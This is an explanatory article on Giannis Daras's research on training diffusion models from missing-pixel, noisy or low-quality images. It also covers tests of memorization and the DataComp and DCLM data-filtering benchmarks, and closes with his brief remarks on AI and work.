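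### Learning from images with missing pixels

Suppose every training image has lost most of its pixels. The obvious approach is to give the network what remains, with noise added, and to score its prediction on the pixels that the trainer has. This fails because the network can put anything in the gaps without affecting its score. Daras, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Ambient Diffusion*, solved the problem by hiding a few more pixels:

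1. Take a training image that lacks a fraction p of its pixels.
2. Hide a further fraction δ of the pixels that remain, and add noise as in ordinary diffusion training.
3. Give the network the result, with a map of the visible pixels, and have it predict the whole clean image.
4. Score the prediction on every pixel the trainer has, including those hidden in step 2.

The input doesn't show which pixels the trainer hid and which were already missing, so the network gets the best score by filling every gap as well as possible. Daras and colleagues compare this to a test in which the students don't know which questions the teacher will grade.

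The training loss is

J(θ) = ½ E‖A(h_θ(Ã, Ãx_t, t) − x₀)‖²

where x₀ is the clean image, x_t is that image with noise at level t, and h_θ is the network's prediction. The matrix A keeps the pixels that the trainer has and sets the others to zero, while Ã does the same after the extra hiding. The clean image appears in the formula only through Ax₀, which is the damaged image that the trainer already has.

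Minimising this loss gives the expected clean image, meaning the average of all clean images that could lie behind the visible pixels, weighted by their probability. The condition is that for every Ã, the average of AᵀA over the possible matrices A has full rank. With missing pixels, that average is a diagonal matrix. It has a 1 for each visible pixel and, for each gap, the probability q that the trainer has the pixel:

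q = (1 − p)δ / ((1 − p)δ + p)

The matrix has full rank whenever q is above zero. The proof splits the loss into a part that no network can reduce and the squared distance between the prediction and the expected clean image. That distance has a weight of 1 at visible pixels and q at gaps. If no weight is zero, the loss reaches its minimum only when the prediction equals the expected clean image at every pixel.

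A 64 by 64 image has 4,096 pixels. If 90% are missing, about 410 remain. Hiding a tenth of those removes another 41, so the network receives 369 pixels and has to fill in 3,727. The trainer can score 41 of the filled pixels, or about 1 in 91, which matches the formula's 0.01 / 0.91.

In theory δ, the share of remaining pixels that the trainer hides, can be as small as the trainer likes, but the team had to raise it when 90% of the pixels were missing because the network otherwise filled the gaps badly. For portraits they hid 30% of the remaining pixels, so about 1 in 31 of the missing pixels had a known value to train against. The proof also assumes that pixels go missing independently of what the picture shows. If a camera lost only its brightest pixels, learning to fill in the pixels that the trainer hid would not reliably teach the network to fill in the ones that the camera lost.

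The guarantee covers filling gaps, not generating new images. Generation requires predicting the expected clean image from a whole noisy image, but this network learned to predict it from only part of one. As an approximation, the team picked one random pattern of gaps and kept it throughout generation.

According to the abstract, the method can learn "even when all the training samples have 90% of their pixels missing", but image quality fell sharply at that level. On celebrity portraits, the FID (lower is better) was 3.26 with complete training images, 11.19 with 80% of pixels missing and 25.53 with 90% missing. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, it rose from 1.85 to 11.70 with only 20% missing. The method still beat AmbientGAN, an earlier approach that Dimakis helped develop, at every corruption level tested on CIFAR-10.

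The network did better at repairing images. On portraits with 60% of pixels missing, it scored 31.5 decibels in a single pass on PSNR, a measure of closeness to the original. A leading method that used a model trained on clean portraits scored 28.2 after 100 steps. The difference partly reflects the Ambient network's training, which taught it to fill random gaps. On animal faces with 40% or 60% of pixels missing, the 100-step method scored slightly higher.

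### Noisy images and the value of a few clean ones

Ambient Diffusion couldn't handle training images that were themselves noisy. Daras, Dimakis and Daskalakis (2024), in *Consistent Diffusion Meets Tweedie*, extended it to that case. The trainer adds more noise to an already noisy image x_n, and the network learns to predict x_n from the result, x_t. A formula then converts this into a prediction of the clean image:

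E[x₀ | x_t] = x_t + σ_t² / (σ_t² − σ_n²) · (E[x_n | x_t] − x_t)

Here σ_n² is the variance of the original noise and σ_t² is the variance of the total noise. If the trainer adds enough noise to double the variance, the fraction equals 2. The expected clean image then lies in the same direction as removing the added noise would move the image, but twice as far.

This works only for noise levels above that of the training data. There are no examples to learn from below that level, so the team added a consistency rule, which requires the network's prediction from a noisy image to equal the average of its predictions from slightly cleaner versions that the model generates. They proved that the two parts together recover the clean distribution, given unlimited data and perfect training. Up to a medium noise level, fine-tuning the open model Stable Diffusion XL on noisy portraits gave results comparable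 to fine-tuning it on clean ones. Without the consistency rule, the images got blurrier as the training data got noisier. The basic method didn't work in early tests with fewer than 100 images.

Real datasets are far from unlimited, and Daras, Cherapanamjeri and Daskalakis (2024), in *How much is a noisy image worth?*, measured how much that matters. They trained more than 80 models on different mixtures of clean and noisy images. The results for ImageNet, with about 1.3 million images, were:

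| Training data | FID |
|---|---|
| All images, clean | 1.41 |
| All images, noisy | 5.32 |
| A tenth of the images, clean | 10.57 |
| A tenth clean and the rest noisy | 1.68 |

A small clean set makes the noisy images much more useful. Noise destroys fine detail first and leaves the broad structure, so a model can learn structure from the many noisy images and texture from the few clean ones. The team wrote that FID is less sensitive to errors in texture than in structure, so the measure favours this kind of mixture.

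They also compared mixtures of clean and noisy images to estimate how many noisy images are worth one clean image. On CIFAR-10, a model trained on 90% of the images, all clean, beat one trained on 30% clean and 70% noisy images. If a noisy image is worth c clean ones, then 0.9 is at least 0.3 + 0.7c, so c is at most 6/7. From many such comparisons, they estimated that one clean image is worth between 1.5 and 1.75 noisy ones at the noise level in the table. This estimate holds only when at least 10% of the data is clean. In their simplified mathematical model, the number of noisy images needed to replace all the clean ones grows exponentially with the number of classes in the data.

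### Data with unknown faults

Both methods require the trainer to know how the data was damaged, but a collection of web images contains blur, compression and bad lighting in unknown amounts. In *Ambient Diffusion Omni*, Daras, Klivans and colleagues (2025) added enough noise to hide these faults. They trained a classifier to tell good images from poor ones at many noise levels. For each poor image, they found the level at which the classifier could do little better than guess, and trained on the image only above that level.

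At very low noise, they relied on the fact that removing a little noise from a patch of fur requires only the pixels nearby, so it doesn't matter much which animal the fur belongs to. Adding suitable patches from cat pictures to a small set of dog pictures improved the FID for generated dogs from 12.08 to 8.92.

In a larger test, the team trained a text-to-image model on four datasets, one of which contained 10.7 million pictures made by an outdated generator. Using those pictures only at high noise improved the FID from 12.37 to 10.61. A common alternative, training on everything and then fine-tuning on the best images, scored slightly better at 10.27 but produced less varied pictures. On ImageNet, the largest model's FID against held-out images improved only slightly, from 2.73 to 2.53.

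The approach works much better for blur than for fog, colour shifts or missing pixels, which stay visible until the noise has destroyed most of the image. Omni is therefore a poor substitute for the 2023 method when pixels are missing, the problem that method was designed for.

Ambient Proteins (2025) applied the same idea to protein structures predicted by Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. Long proteins often have low-confidence predictions, which earlier training sets left out but the new method treated as noisy data. For proteins of 700 residues (amino-acid units), the new model generated more varied shapes than the best earlier one and had higher designability. Designability is the share of generated shapes for which software can find an amino-acid sequence that it predicts will fold correctly, so it is not a laboratory result.

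Ambient Dataloops, which MIT Sloan lists as a July 2026 conference paper, uses the model to improve its own training set. The model cleans up the poor examples, and the next round of training treats the cleaned versions as slightly less noisy. Continuing to treat them as noisy limits the damage if the model has introduced mistakes. *ADG* (2025) extends the method beyond images, using it to repair partly corrupted datasets for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from recorded actions and rewards.

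### Does corrupted data prevent memorization?

Training on damaged data might also keep a model from reproducing individual training images, a problem known as memorization. In the 2023 work, Daras and colleagues fine-tuned an image generator on 3,000 celebrity portraits, once with complete images and once with 80% of the pixels removed. They generated 10,000 images from each version and used another network to measure how similar each image was to its closest training image. The version trained on complete portraits often produced near-copies. Images from the other version had clearly lower similarity scores, and the team saw no near-copies among them.

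The lower similarity doesn't prove that the models memorized less, though, because the portraits from the damaged data were also of lower quality, and a badly drawn copy may score lower than a good one. Daras and colleagues wrote in the abstract on Daras's website that such models "do not memorize any individual training sample", but in the paper's abstract they wrote only that the models are "less likely" to do so. The paper supports the weaker wording. In it, they wrote that they couldn't guarantee the privacy of any training image, and they strongly discouraged using the method where privacy matters.

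The usual similarity test can also miss memorized images. In the 2024 work on noisy data, Daras and colleagues used image restoration as a more sensitive test. They hid whole faces or large objects in images from LAION, a public collection of web images, and had Stable Diffusion XL fill them in. Some results matched the originals almost pixel for pixel, although nobody could have guessed the hidden part from the rest. The model's makers hadn't disclosed its training data, but memorization is the most likely explanation. In a second version of the test, they added heavy noise to the images and found many more near-copies than with the usual method. On this test, a model fine-tuned on noisy portraits memorized less than one fine-tuned on clean portraits.

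Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), in *Does Generation Require Memorization?*, tried to reduce memorization without losing quality. They started from the observation that a perfectly trained diffusion model can only reproduce its training images, because it moves a noisy picture towards those images, and most strongly towards the nearest ones. A model produces new images only because the network doesn't fit its training data perfectly.

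Their method makes one noisy copy of each training image before training begins. The network learns from these copies at high noise levels, where a picture's overall structure forms, and from the clean originals only at low noise levels, where it gains detail. Using only one noisy copy per image is essential. If the training set were a single image, a perfect model trained the ordinary way and stopped partway through generation would output that image with different noise each time, and averaging many outputs would reveal the original. With the new method, it would output the same noisy copy every time, so averaging would reveal nothing more.

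That argument covers only the first part of generation. The model learns the second part from the clean originals, and if it fitted them perfectly, it would still turn every picture into a training image. Shah and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that joining the two parts won't produce memorized images under reasonable assumptions, so the case for the method rests on experiments. With only 300 portraits, some settings gave a better combination of FID and memorization than ordinary training. This is stronger evidence than the 2023 test because it compares quality and copying together. However, with too little or too much noise, the model behaved like an ordinary one.

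### Competitions to choose better data

Daras also contributed to two large projects that looked for better ways to filter out poor data instead of training on it. DataComp (2023) and its successor for language models, DCLM (2024), fixed the model and training recipe, so entrants could raise their scores only by improving the data. Most machine-learning contests fix the data and let entrants change the model.

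DataComp offered a pool of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web, with smaller pools of 1.28 billion, 128 million and 12.8 million for teams with less computing power. Entrants chose a subset, trained a CLIP model on it and tested the model on 38 tasks. The organisers' best filter kept images that resembled those in ImageNet and whose captions matched them well according to an existing CLIP model. About 1.4 billion pairs passed. The model trained on them correctly identified 79.2% of ImageNet test images without training on that task, 3.7 percentage points more than OpenAI's CLIP model of the same size. Selecting images that resembled ImageNet gave the model some advantage on this test.

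DCLM's pool held 240 trillion tokens of web text. The best filter was a simple classifier trained to recognise text resembling instruction-and-answer data and popular posts from a Reddit forum for plain explanations. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on the top-scoring tenth of the documents, scored 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects. That was a strong result for a small model trained on public data, although GPT-4 had reached 86% in 2023.

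Later datasets have outperformed both. Data Filtering Networks (2023) reached 84.4% on ImageNet with a larger CLIP model, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC (2024) beat DCLM's data by 5.6 points on MMLU in a comparison of 8-billion-parameter models.

Daras's part in these projects was small compared with his part in Ambient Diffusion. His publications page lists him 13th of 34 authors on DataComp, and he was one of many on DCLM. In their work on noisy images, Daras and colleagues cited DataComp as an example of filtering that either keeps or rejects each image. They objected to this approach because a blurry photograph can still show what kinds of objects appear in a scene.

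### Daras on AI and work

In September 2026 MIT Sloan asked three new professors, including Daras, what they had learned about AI and work. He said he studies how models are trained, not their effect on jobs, but uses them daily. As a doctoral student he had spent much of his time watching experiments for hardware faults and unstable training, work he said AI agents "can now handle reliably". He added that almost everyone is "still only scratching the surface" of what AI can do.

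*Ambient Discrete Diffusion* (2026), published the following month, is an example of the change. It extends his own method to discrete data. Its authors reported using generative AI to help develop the proofs, write parts of the code and run the experiments, and said they had reviewed all of this work.
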